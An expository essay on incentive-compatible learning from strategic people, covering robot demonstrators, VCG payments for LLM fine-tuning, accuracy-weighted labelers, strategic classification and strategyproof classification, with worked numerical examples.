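Someone who steers a delivery robot 15 metres around every pedestrian just to raise an average delivers her own parcels late. Fickinger and colleagues count this loss in her utility, along with what she gets from the robot's later behavior. Each further demonstration adds to the loss from lying, while a longer deployment increases the gain.

They analyze this trade-off in a game based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among actions with different rewards. Each person knows how much she values each action, and her values add up to 1. People take turns operating the robot for T rounds each, and every action affects all of them. The robot observes which actions they choose but not how much anyone values them. At the end, it chooses one action by itself.

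Suppose a person's favorite action is worth 0.5 to her and the next best is worth 0.4. According to Theorem 7, if she operates the robot for more than 50 rounds, always choosing her favorite is better than any strategy that chooses it less than 90% of the time. Over 51 rounds, such a strategy involves at least six inferior choices. Each one costs her at least 0.1, so she loses at least 0.6, and the robot's single action can't be worth more than 0.5 to her. In general, the theorem requires

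$$T > \frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}$$

where R* is the value of her favorite, Δ is its lead over the next best action, and γ is the share of honest choices that the designer wants to guarantee.

Three demonstrators would have to operate the robot for 153 rounds in total before it took a single action alone, which is a lot of work for one action. If it then acted 100 times, a successful lie could be worth 100 times as much, and each person would need more than 5,000 rounds. Developers usually want a short demonstration phase and a long deployment, and everyone who would benefit from the robot has to wait. The approach makes more sense where people would do the work anyway, such as couriers who already steer robots along their routes.

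Theorem 7 also does not rule out occasional lies. One inferior choice lowers a person's payoff by only 0.1, so a learning rule that reacts to single choices could still reward it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a less sensitive rule, in which the action a person chooses most often counts as her vote and the robot performs the action with the most votes. To change her vote, she has to choose something else in at least half of her rounds. Honesty is then best whatever the others do (Corollary 1), provided that T > 2C/ε, where T is the number of rounds, C is a limit on how much anyone values an action, and ε is a minimum lead for everyone's favorite. With C = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, anything over 10 rounds is enough. This rule allows more than two outcomes and has no dictator, which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out when people lose nothing by lying and may have any preferences.

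Both results require that demonstrators don't react to one another's choices, a condition Fickinger and colleagues don't state. Suppose one person values actions A, B and C at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each gets an average of 0.3 per round if both choose their favorites on their own turns, and 0.4 if both always choose B. If the second person chooses B only as long as the first does, the first does better by never choosing her favorite, however long the demonstrations last.

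### Voting by demonstrating

Even one demonstration can discourage a lie. Suppose three people choose among three actions by plurality, with ties broken at random, and one of them values the actions at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for her second choice and one for her third. If she votes for her favorite, the three-way tie is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she lies. But if she votes by performing an action, she gets the value of that action as well as the value of the group's choice. Performing her favorite then gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, while performing her second choice gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

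In a follow-up paper, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that one third of the values a person could have in this election could lead her to lie when she announces her vote, compared with one ninth when she demonstrates it. Their first paper instead gives one ninth as the size of the reduction. The geometry of the problem supports the later figures, so the reduction is two ninths.

Even if people honestly demonstrate their favorite actions, the robot still can't tell which action is best for the group. The two people who value B at 0.4 would demonstrate only A and C, which are each worth 0.6 in total, and the robot would never learn that B is worth 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues therefore design a procedure that gets people to reveal a full ranking. The robot repeatedly asks each person for an action and performs it only if she hasn't chosen it before, so she goes through her actions in order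 of preference. Her first choice earns 1 point, her second 1/2, her third 1/3 and so on. After each round the robot may stop and pick an action at random, and there is a one-half chance that it does so at some point in the procedure. Otherwise it picks an action at the end with probability proportional to that action's points. People who prefer rewards sooner have a reason to start with their favorites.

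Theorem 9 bounds the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare this procedure achieves, so a higher ratio is worse. With M actions, the ratio is at most on the order of √(M log M), however many people take part. For 100 actions, this expression is about 21, while choosing at random has a worst-case ratio of 100. The comparison is rough because the bound also has an unknown constant factor.

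The published procedure also lets a person avoid giving points to other actions by repeating an earlier choice, though the repeat itself earns her nothing. Suppose one person cares only about A and another ranks the actions B, C, A. A wins 36% of the final draws if the first person goes through all three actions, and 47% if she keeps repeating A. The robot could close this loophole by requiring a new action each time.

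### How high the stakes have to be

The follow-up paper extends the idea from single actions to whole routes. Fickinger and colleagues call a learning setup *collegial* when people obtain enough of the reward through their own work, and they prove that honesty is then best under every learning rule. Let s be the weight a person puts on the consequences of her own demonstration, compared with the robot's later behavior. For rewards that are whole numbers no larger than K, Fickinger and colleagues require s to be greater than K, because a person who lies loses at least s and should gain at most K.

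That bound is correct for a single choice. For a longer task, K must be the largest total reward, but the paper defines it as the largest reward for one step. Suppose a route has ten steps worth 0 or 1 each, and s is 2. The demonstrator loses 2 by taking one bad step, but that step might change the robot's route from one worth 0 to one worth 10. In the paper's gridworld simulation, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when s exceeded 100, and social welfare then rose considerably.

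High stakes also produce useful demonstrations only if people want from the robot what they want from their own work. The courier who cuts through crowds because she is paid per parcel may want the robot to go around them, but higher stakes only make her demonstrate the fast route more reliably. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's chatbot Tay would not have sent offensive messages if it had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the sender. That is plausible, but the chatbot would then have learned what people write when their employer might be reading, which may differ from what they want a chatbot to say.

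### Charging people for their influence

Labelers don't face such consequences, so a developer who wants them to lose something by lying has to add a penalty. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule does this by choosing the option with the highest total reported value and charging each person for the harm her report does to everyone else.

Suppose one labeler values option a at 3 and two others value option b at 2 each. Option b wins by 4 to 3. Without the second labeler, option a would have won by 3 to 2. Because of her report, the first labeler loses 3 and the third gains 2, so she pays the difference of 1. The third labeler pays 1 for the same reason, and the first pays nothing. The first labeler could make option a win by claiming to value it at 5, but she would then pay 4, the value that the other two lose, for something worth 3 to her. The second labeler can't gain by understating her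 value either. If she reports 1.5, option b still wins and she still pays 1. If she reports less than 1, option a wins, and she gives up something worth 2 to avoid a payment of 1.

The general argument is short. If the rule picks x, person i's value minus her payment is

$$v_i(x) - \Big[\max_{x'} \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x') - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x)\Big] = \sum_j v_j(x) - \max_{x'} \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x')$$

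She can't affect the last term. The sum before it is the group's total value, computed from her true value and the others' reported values. If she reports honestly, the rule maximizes that sum.

VCG can therefore take into account how strongly people feel without giving them a reason to exaggerate, which the median rule can't do. In the grants example, seven users have a weight of −0.1 and three have a weight of 1. The median rule makes the college chatbot say as little as possible about grants. VCG adds up the weights, gets 2.3, and makes the chatbot say as much as possible. Nobody pays anything, because removing any one user wouldn't change the result.

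### Payments in language model training

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company maximizes the total reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

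They prove that without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying. If it values some responses more than others and gives even the worst one some value, it gains by understating the worst one's value, whatever the other groups report. This assumes that the trained model still gives every response a nonzero probability. The incentive disappears if each group pays the others' total value under the model the company would have trained without it, minus their total value under the actual model. Both totals include the penalty, as if the original model were another participant that always reports truthfully.

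In a small example, two groups have one member each. The first values response A at 1 and response B at 0.6, and the second values A at 0.6 and B at 1. The original model gives each response half the time, and the penalty is 0.2 times the KL divergence.

| First group's report | Chance of A | Value to the group | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 1 for A, 0.6 for B | 50% | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
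| False: 1 for A, 0 for B | 95% | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Sun and colleagues also show that, for common penalties including KL divergence, any other payment rule that makes honest reporting the best choice differs from this one only by amounts that don't depend on the group's own report. Even if the reward models used in training differ from the reported ones by up to ε on any response, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. With five members and an error of 0.02, they could gain at most 0.2, while the model could be worth up to 5 to the group.

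The main practical difficulty is the amount of computing required. To calculate what each group owes, the company has to find out which model it would have trained without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can compare against models saved during the main run, which requires no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can cut the extra runs short, which preserves honesty but may leave the company owing money to a group.

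The experiments used Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta, with simulated groups that disagreed about harmlessness and humor, or about the quality and faithfulness of summaries. A group could get a model it liked better by inflating its size or by exaggerating its differences from the other group. With the payments in place, honesty gave the best result in every setting reported. The VCG argument already guarantees this result, because the company chose from a fixed set of blended models. The experiments show that the lies work on real models, but because the groups were simulated, they are little evidence of how people would respond to the payments.

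In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and Kong (2024) design a mechanism for labelers who give probabilities instead of picking a winner. Under this mechanism, truthful reporting leads to the welfare-maximizing result. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) study advertisers who want to influence a model's answers. Their method draws candidate answers and picks one using weights based on the reported rewards. As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches what training with a KL penalty would produce. A system could in principle estimate the outcome without a given advertiser by reweighting the same candidates, which would avoid the extra training runs.

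### Who can pay, and for what

VCG measures welfare in money, and some people have more money than others. In their follow-up paper, Fickinger and colleagues object to voting systems in which people pay to express stronger preferences, because unequal wealth makes it hard to infer how much someone cares from what she will pay. In the grants example, the three users who need the information might have less to spend than the seven who are annoyed by it. If each of the three would therefore pay less than about 23 cents for a benefit that one of the seven would pay a dollar for, the reported total turns negative and the chatbot leaves the information out.

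A developer can offset the charge by paying every labeler a fixed fee and deducting what the labeler owes. The fee doesn't depend on the labeler's report, so it doesn't change her incentives. But it doesn't stop wealthier people from reporting higher values.

Prices are also a poor fit for moral views. Someone who believes that robots should never brush past pedestrians would have to put a sum of money on that belief, and might owe money if she got her way. Some people would refuse to name a sum, and the rule would then assign their view a value of zero.

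Coalitions are another weakness. If the two labelers who prefer b each claim to value it at 4 instead of 2, b would still win by 4 to 3 with either one of them removed, so neither pays anything. The labeler who prefers a can do something similar alone by opening a second account and reporting a value of 5 from each. Option a then wins by 10 to 4, and it would still win by 5 to 4 with only one of the accounts, so neither account pays anything.

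### Influence earned by accuracy

People who label repeatedly can pay for a lie with their future influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask each labeler for the probability that the first of two responses is better. The system averages these probabilities, giving some labelers more weight than others, and trains on the result. It then learns from customers which response was really better and updates every labeler's weight:

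$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i \left(1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error of labeler } i\right)$$

Every labeler starts with a weight of 1. All weights fall over time, but inaccurate labelers' weights fall faster. If a labeler believes the first response is better with probability q and reports r, her expected squared error is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when r = q. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports it has an expected error of 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, the expected error rises to 0.30.

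The exact form of the update affects whether labelers gain by exaggerating. Hedge, a popular alternative, multiplies each weight by exp(−η × error), where η sets how fast weights change. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that this update rewards exaggeration. With η = 0.5, the labeler who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.75.

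Hao and Duan also bound how much the system loses by not knowing in advance who is most accurate. With N labelers, T rounds and a suitable α, its total squared error exceeds that of the best labeler by at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

For five labelers and 500 rounds, this is about 60, or 0.12 per round. Always reporting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 per round, so the guarantee is meaningful but loose. If the developer updates the model weekly, as in Hao and Duan's example, 500 rounds take almost ten years.

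In simulations with five workers of very different accuracy, the best one held over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the system could get a report from only one worker per round, a modified rule raised the best worker's chance of being selected to nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, older language model, to detect whether radio channels were busy, using measurements from about 500,000 transmissions. Their rule corrected more of the original model's mistakes than any method they compared it with. The reports came from radio sensors, so this experiment doesn't test whether people would be honest.

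### What a labeler does with her influence

These guarantees assume that labelers want weight for its own sake. Most of the demonstrators and labelers studied here want a particular policy and value weight only as a way to get it. A labeler could report accurately for years and then use her influence to push through a false report on the one question she cares about, especially in the final round, when she has no future weight to protect.

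Removing her influence would take time. Hao and Duan calculate how quickly a more accurate worker overtakes an established one. With five workers and 500 rounds, a worker with ten times a rival's weight would stay ahead for about 430 rounds, even if her average squared error were 0.1 higher throughout. A rule that finds the best labeler and gives her over 90% of the weight is also close to a dictatorship, which is more dangerous if she has an interest in the result.

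Whether the median is truthful depends on what people want. In 2024 they argued that it isn't, because labelers would all try to report the number the system was going to pick. This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, which assumes that voters want a result close to their ideal, because these labelers want their own report to be the one chosen.

Even a labeler who wants only influence may do slightly better by misreporting. The proof is about her weight, but her influence depends on her share of the total weight. Suppose ten labelers have equal weights, nine of them report 1, and the tenth believes the probability is 0.5. If the nine are wrong, they lose a lot of weight, so whatever weight the tenth keeps is a larger share of the total. With α = 0.3, she gains a tiny amount by reporting about 0.43 instead of 0.5. This problem is minor because the gain shrinks with α.

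### Disputes without a right answer

Track records work best when someone can check the facts. In the 2026 paper, workers report whether a road is congested or a radio channel is in use, and sensors later record the answer. The method tolerates some errors in these records. If the recorded answer is wrong with probability at most ε, a worker's best report differs from her true belief by at most ε, and the system's average error per round exceeds the earlier bound by at most 2ε.

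No sensor can measure how far a robot ought to stay from pedestrians. The 2024 paper uses customers' verdicts as the truth, so labelers are scored on how well they predict what customers will say. Suppose 70% of customers dislike information about grants. A labeler who needs it and reports her own preference, 1, has an expected squared error of 0.70. A labeler who predicts the customers' verdicts and reports 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21. With the step size for five labelers and 500 rounds, the first labeler would end up with roughly a millionth of the second one's weight. She can keep her influence by predicting the majority's view, but then her own preference never reaches the system.

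Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, score web pages without a record of the truth and reward high scores with a place in a language model's summary. A page earns points when it agrees with another page about the same claim, and loses points when its stance on one claim matches the other page's stance on a different claim. A page that supports every claim would match equally often in both comparisons, so it scores zero. If half the claims are true and two careful pages are each right 90% of the time, they agree on the same claim 82% of the time and match on different claims 50% of the time, for a score of 0.32. The claims used to judge a page come from the other pages, so the page's author can't choose them.

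This still assumes that every claim is either correct or incorrect and that honest sources disagree only when one of them makes a mistake. Suppose people in two camps, with 70% and 30% of the population, take opposite sides on every question, and each camp answers yes half the time. A sincere member of the smaller camp agrees with a random person on the same question 30% of the time, and her answer matches a random person's answer to a different question 50% of the time, so her score is −0.2. If she answered like the larger camp, it would be +0.2. If the method were applied to values, she would therefore score higher by misreporting hers.

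## Strategic classification

The people an AI system makes decisions about can have a reason to mislead it, as can the people who help to train it. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, applicants who know which features the model uses can change those features. *Strategic classification* means learning a decision rule for people who will spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the problem with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used that number to choose pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

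### Publishing a rule and anticipating the response

Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two moves. The learner first publishes a classifier f, which accepts or rejects a person according to her features x. She then sees f and may change her features from x to y, which costs her c(x,y). If acceptance is worth 1 to her and rejection 0, she picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x,y). Write Δ(x) for her choice and h(x) for the correct decision, which depends on her original features. The learner wants the rule that is most often right after people have responded:

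$$\max_f \; \Pr\left[f(\Delta(x)) = h(x)\right]$$

Suppose people have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those with 5 or more qualify. Each point of apparent score costs 0.5, so anyone can afford up to two extra points. If the learner accepts apparent scores of 5 or more, everyone with a true score of at least 3 gets in. If it moves the cutoff to 7, only people with a true score of at least 5 can afford to reach it. (A person at exactly 5 would pay 1 for something worth 1, and we can assume that she does.)

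Under the higher cutoff, everyone with a true score between 5 and 7 shows a 7, but the decisions are correct because the learner set the cutoff to account for this misreporting. A strategyproof rule would instead give people no reason to change their scores.

Some institutions keep their rules secret instead. Hardt and colleagues point out that a rule can leak, that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions, and that regulation sometimes requires openness.

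### What the learner has to know about costs

The main guarantee covers *separable* costs, which have the form

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

In the example, c₁ and c₂ both equal half the score. When costs are separable, two people with the same c₁ find exactly the same features worth reaching in order to be accepted. No published rule can then accept one and reject the other, so the learner loses nothing by considering only cutoffs on c₂.

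The algorithm starts from a sample of people with their original features and correct labels. For each possible cutoff, it works out who would find it worth reaching and counts the wrong decisions, then publishes the cutoff with the fewest. Given enough examples, its accuracy is very likely within any chosen ε of the best that a published rule could achieve, however complicated h is. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the stated bound requires about 400,000 examples, which is probably far more than necessary because the algorithm has to learn only one number.

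A rule with close to the best achievable accuracy may still be inaccurate. If people can fake every informative feature for free, even the best published rule can only accept everyone or reject everyone. The learner also needs examples from before people had a reason to change their features.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes separable costs as unrealistic because they require that, for any two sets of features, changing one into the other has zero cost in at least one direction. This is reasonable for scores, since anyone can do worse on purpose, but not for job applications. Rewriting a hospital job application to suit a school takes work, and so does the reverse.

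Hardt and colleagues extend the method to costs that are the minimum of several separable costs, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of separable costs. For general costs, they prove that getting very close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. The problem is NP-hard even if the learner already knows the correct decision for everyone.

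### The burden on qualified people

With the cutoff at 7, a qualified person with a true score of 5.5 has to pay 0.75 for an acceptance worth 1. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to be accepted:

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{y:\, f(y)=1} c(x,y) \;\middle|\; x \text{ qualifies}\right]$$

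This includes the cost facing people who decide that acceptance isn't worth it.

| Cutoff | True scores that get in | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 and above | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | 4 and above | 10% | 0.05 |
| 7 | 5 and above | 0% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 6 and above | 10% | 0.45 |

Moving the cutoff from 5 to 6 halves the mistakes and adds 0.05 to the burden. Moving it from 6 to 7 removes the rest but adds another 0.15. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the one a learner would choose if it ignored gaming also imposes a higher burden. They argue that the right cutoff will often lie between the two extremes. After a natural disaster, for example, people in need may find it very hard to change their features, but an aid organization with a limited budget can't afford to ignore false claims.

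The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose a second group has the same true scores, but each extra point costs its members 1, perhaps because they have less money or time, so they can gain at most one point. At a cutoff of 7, their social burden is 0.40, twice the first group's, and the fifth of qualified members with true scores below 6 give up. At a cutoff of 6, the gap between the groups' burdens is only 0.05. In general, if the second group's costs are κ times the first group's, the gap is κ − 1 times the first group's burden, so raising the cutoff widens the gap whenever it increases that burden.

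A cutoff of 6 would be right for the second group, but it would let in unqualified members of the first. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives an algorithm for choosing a rule when groups have different separable costs, if those costs satisfy a further condition.

Guarding against gaming can burden one group more than another even when raising a score is equally hard for both. Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the cutoff to guard against gaming therefore adds more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. The researchers used real scores and repayment records, but they assumed how hard it is to raise a score instead of measuring it.

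### When the learner is wrong about costs

If raising an apparent score by one point actually costs 0.25, people can raise theirs by up to four points. A cutoff of 7 then admits everyone with a true score of 3 or more, just as a cutoff of 5 does when each point costs 0.5. If each point costs 1, a cutoff of 7 rejects qualified people with true scores between 5 and 6.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) measures how much gaming can reduce accuracy on a spam dataset. One classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once spammers could respond, where guessing would score 50%. The cost function was partly linear and partly quadratic. A method that used the correct cost function restored accuracy to about 80%, unless the quadratic part had little weight. Hardt and colleagues tested a less exact cost model on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their method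 beat a standard classifier even with significant errors in the cost model and only a little gaming.

Sometimes the learner can estimate costs from the way people respond. In the example, everyone with a true score between 5 and 7 shows exactly 7, so nobody shows a score between 5 and 7. The learner can infer from the width of this gap that people will add at most two points to their scores. If costs vary from person to person, the gap is blurred and the learner can infer only a range of costs.

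People also need time to learn how a rule works. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest that an institution could raise its cutoff gradually as people get better at gaming the rule.

### Gaming and real improvement

So far, extra points have changed only how qualified a person looks. If people instead earn them by studying, which makes them better qualified, the best cutoff is different. At a cutoff of 5, everyone with a true score between 3 and 5 studies until she qualifies, and every decision is correct. At a cutoff of 7, those people don't study, because reaching the cutoff would take more effort than it is worth to them. The cutoff of 7, which works perfectly against gaming, therefore prevents a fifth of the population from improving.

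An applicant's new score doesn't show whether she improved or only gamed the classifier, but her later performance can. If most people who barely reach the cutoff go on to do badly, they were probably gaming. If they do as well as others with the same score, their effort probably helped them.

The designer can also choose features that are hard to raise without real improvement. A lender might reward paying down debt but not opening several new accounts. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on classifiers that steer people's efforts toward socially useful changes. The social burden includes both effort that improves a person and effort that only improves her appearance, so a high burden is less worrying if people get something useful from their effort.

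### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

Developers often retrain a model on recent data, but the previous version may have already changed how people behave. Suppose the learner in the example ignores gaming, starts with a cutoff of 5, and later finds out who was really qualified. Everyone with a true score between 3 and 5 showed exactly 5, and almost none of them were qualified, so retraining moves the cutoff slightly above 5. Applicants then adjust to the new cutoff, and the next retraining raises it again.

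The process stops at about 6. Half the people who show exactly 6 have true scores between 5 and 6, so they qualify, and the other half have true scores between 4 and 5, so they don't. Rejecting everyone who shows 6 would therefore no longer reduce mistakes on the latest data. The learner still misclassifies a tenth of the population, although a cutoff of 7 would classify everyone correctly.

*Performative prediction* is the general name for problems in which a deployed model changes the data it will be judged on. Huang and colleagues cite the 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues on this subject when they warn that a learning rule can influence what people report. Write D(θ) for the data that people produce when the model with parameter θ is in use. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back:

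$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\left[\text{loss}(z;\theta)\right]$$

The best model, by contrast, has the lowest loss after the data have responded to it:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\text{loss}(z;\theta)\right]$$

In the example, every cutoff from 6 to 7 is stable if the learner keeps the current one whenever several fit the data equally well, but 7 is the most accurate. Milli and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the stable cutoffs form an interval like this one, with the most accurate cutoff at the top. They see the lower stable cutoffs as an advantage, because an institution can choose one that reduces the social burden and still have no reason to change it later.

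The data can also change without anyone trying to influence the model. Drivers who see a forecast of congestion on one road may take another, which makes the forecast wrong.

Retraining gives people another reason to act strategically, because their behavior now affects the next rule as well as the current decision. An and Du describe this problem in repeated auctions where the seller revises the rules after seeing past bids. Bidders can learn to exploit the revisions without fully knowing how the seller makes them. In the score example, one applicant among thousands has little influence on the next cutoff, but a company that prepares many of the applications might influence it substantially.

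### A moderation rule that users write around

A platform may learn from labelers which posts break its norms, train a filter on their judgments, and then find that users rewrite their posts to get past it. Ahmadi and colleagues model a user who intends to say x but gains attention by moving her post toward a popular trend e, such as a false rumor about an election. If she publishes z, her utility is

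$$\mathbb{1}[z \text{ passes the filter}] \times z^\top e \;-\; c\,\lVert z - x\rVert^2$$

Suppose one number measures how strongly a post repeats the rumor. Without a filter, a user who originally meant to post at x publishes at x + e/(2c). If e is 1 and c is 0.25, every user wants to go 2 points beyond what she originally meant. The filter removes posts above 5.

| What the user means to say | What she posts without a filter | What happens with the filter |
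|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | She posts 4 |
| 4 | 6 | She posts 5 |
| 6 | 8 | She posts 5 |
| 10 | 12 | She posts 10, and the filter removes it |

Ahmadi and colleagues measure *social distortion* by the squared distance between what a user means and what she posts, counting only users whose original message would have passed. For the user who means 4, the filter reduces the distortion from 4 to 1. They therefore recommend placing the filter's boundary close to many posts, so that it restrains users without removing many posts.

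A stricter filter also restricts more speech. The researchers set a limit on the share of users whose preferred post the filter would block, then look for the filter that prevents the most distortion within that limit. The user who means 4 counts toward the limit because the filter would block the 6 she wanted to post, even though her edited post stays up. Finding the best filter is NP-hard even when its boundary must be a straight line (or a flat surface in higher dimensions), so they propose approximations and test them on synthetic data. The platform also has to know which trend is harmful and have examples of posts that users haven't yet altered.

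A harder problem for a learned norm is that the model treats every rewritten post as a real change in what the user says. The user who means 6 might reach 5 by making a milder claim, or by replacing a banned word with a code word that all her readers understand. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a change like hers beneficial, but if she uses a code word, she has only gamed the filter. They note that users disguise hashtags and key terms this way. If the platform retrains its filter to catch the new code word, users can invent another.

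### When the labelers lie instead

In strategic classification, the training labels are correct and the people being classified change their features. *Strategyproof classification* deals with the reverse case, in which the features are fixed and the people who supply the labels may lie. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2008), in *Strategyproof classification under constant hypotheses*, studied a learner that can only label everything positive or label everything negative.

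*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) compares this choice to a vote on a strike, where each department's representative reports how many members support it. Suppose one department has two members in favor and one against, and another has two against. With honest reports, the strike loses three to two. If the first representative claims that all three of her members support it, the strike goes ahead, and the decision overrules one of her members instead of two.

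A simple fix is to count everyone in a department as siding with its majority. No representative can then gain by lying, even as part of a coalition. Meir and colleagues prove that this rule has an approximation ratio of at most 3, meaning that it never overrules more than three times as many people as necessary. The ratio comes close to 3 when one department of 101 has 51 members in favor of the strike and 50 against, and another department of 101 is unanimously against. Each side then counts for 101, and if the tie goes to the strike, the decision overrules 151 people instead of 51, for a ratio of 2.96.

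No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio. Suppose two equally large departments are unanimous, one for the strike and one against. If opposition in the second weakens to a bare majority, the decision must stay the same, because its representative still opposes the strike and would otherwise submit whichever report prevented the strike. The same is true if support in the first weakens to a bare majority instead. The rule therefore makes the same decision in both cases, and in one of them it overrules almost three times as many people as necessary.

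A lottery can reduce the ratio to 2. Suppose calling off the strike would overrule fewer people, and let p be the share of all members who belong to departments that favor it. At least half of those members really do favor it, so any decision must overrule at least a share of p/2. If the lottery chooses the strike with probability q, the worst-case ratio is

$$1 + \frac{2q(1-p)}{p}$$

Choosing each side with probability proportional to its size sets q = p and gives a ratio of 3 − 2p, which is close to 3 when p is small. Meir and colleagues instead make the probabilities proportional to the squares of the sizes, so that q = p²/(p² + (1−p)²). The ratio then peaks at 2, when the sides are equal. They prove that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a lower ratio.

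The results for more than two classifiers assume that everyone labels the same examples and cares equally about each. For instance, managers label the same 1,000 emails to train a company's spam filter. The head of research might mark every message from the sales department as spam to offset colleagues who find some of them useful. A deterministic strategyproof rule may have a ratio that grows at least in proportion to the number of managers. Random dictatorship, which here fits the classifier to the labels of one randomly chosen manager, keeps the ratio at 3 or less. Carefully setting each manager's odds of being chosen improves the guarantee to 3 − 2/n for n managers, or 2.8 for ten. If some available classifier can match each manager's own labels perfectly, the guarantee is 2 − 2/n.

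These bounds apply when the managers label every email that matters. If they label only a random sample, exact strategyproofness becomes almost impossible. For that case, Meir and colleagues bound the expected error by assuming, for example, that people don't lie for a gain smaller than some ε.

### What carries over to demonstrators

In strategic classification, the learner can tell people apart because they must give something up to change their features. If they could raise their apparent scores without losing anything, everyone could reach any cutoff and the score would be useless. A labeler loses almost nothing by clicking falsely, so anticipating lies in this way offers little protection against her. It is more promising for a demonstrator whose lie makes her own deliveries late.

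But a demonstrator's best lie is harder to predict than an applicant's. An applicant faces a published cutoff, and other applicants' scores don't affect whether she gets in. In the delivery robot example, the third demonstrator's best report depends on what the other two show. A designer therefore can't correct for exaggeration just by subtracting a fixed distance from every demonstration. A demonstrator who knows about the correction will also exaggerate more if doing so has no downside for her.

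In strategic classification, the learner can also aim for correct decisions and treat the applicants' wishes as an obstacle, whereas a robot learning preferences must find out what the demonstrators want.

The social burden in strategic classification also arises in learning from demonstrators. If the designer assumes that everyone exaggerates by 2 metres and subtracts that amount, an honest demonstrator who wants 6 metres is treated as wanting 4. She has to show 8 to register her real preference, and if she finds that difficult or dishonest, she loses influence to people who exaggerate.

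Performative prediction matters wherever developers collect new demonstrations or labels after deployment. Pedestrians may learn to step aside for a robot that passes too close, and the next round of data will then make it seem that robots need less room. An and Du note that deployed chatbots and moderation filters change both their future inputs and the feedback people give on them. Combining labels in a strategyproof way and designing a filter that anticipates how users will rephrase their posts address separate problems, so a developer who has done one may still need the other.

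## What strategyproofness costs in welfare

Using the median stops the third demonstrator from gaining by lying, but it doesn't give the distance that suits the group best. The loss in welfare depends on what the median is compared with. The table gives the total squared error for the three people who want 1, 2 and 6 metres.

| Rule and behavior | Distance | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average, everyone honest | 3 | 14 |
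| Median | 2 | 17 |
| Average, third person lies without limit | 6 | 41 |
| Average, reports between 0 and 10, third person lies | 4.33 | 19.33 |
| Average, reports between 0 and 10, everyone exaggerates | 3.33 | 14.33 |

Welfare under the median is 3 lower than under the average when everyone reports honestly, and 24 higher than under the average when one person misreports without restriction. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the first assumes that nobody takes an easy gain from misreporting and the second assumes that only one person does.

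In the last row, the first two people want less distance and show 0, while the third wants more and shows 10. This is an equilibrium because, given what the others show, each person could do better only by going beyond the limits. The lies largely offset each other, and the group ends up better off than under the median. A rule that is easy to manipulate can therefore still give good results when everyone manipulates it.

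### Averaging as a median in disguise

In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, Renault and Trannoy (2005) showed that a vote whose outcome is a weighted average has a single equilibrium outcome, and they gave a median formula for it. In an earlier working paper, *Protecting Minorities through Voting Rules*, they noted that voters typically misrepresent their tastes by taking extreme positions.

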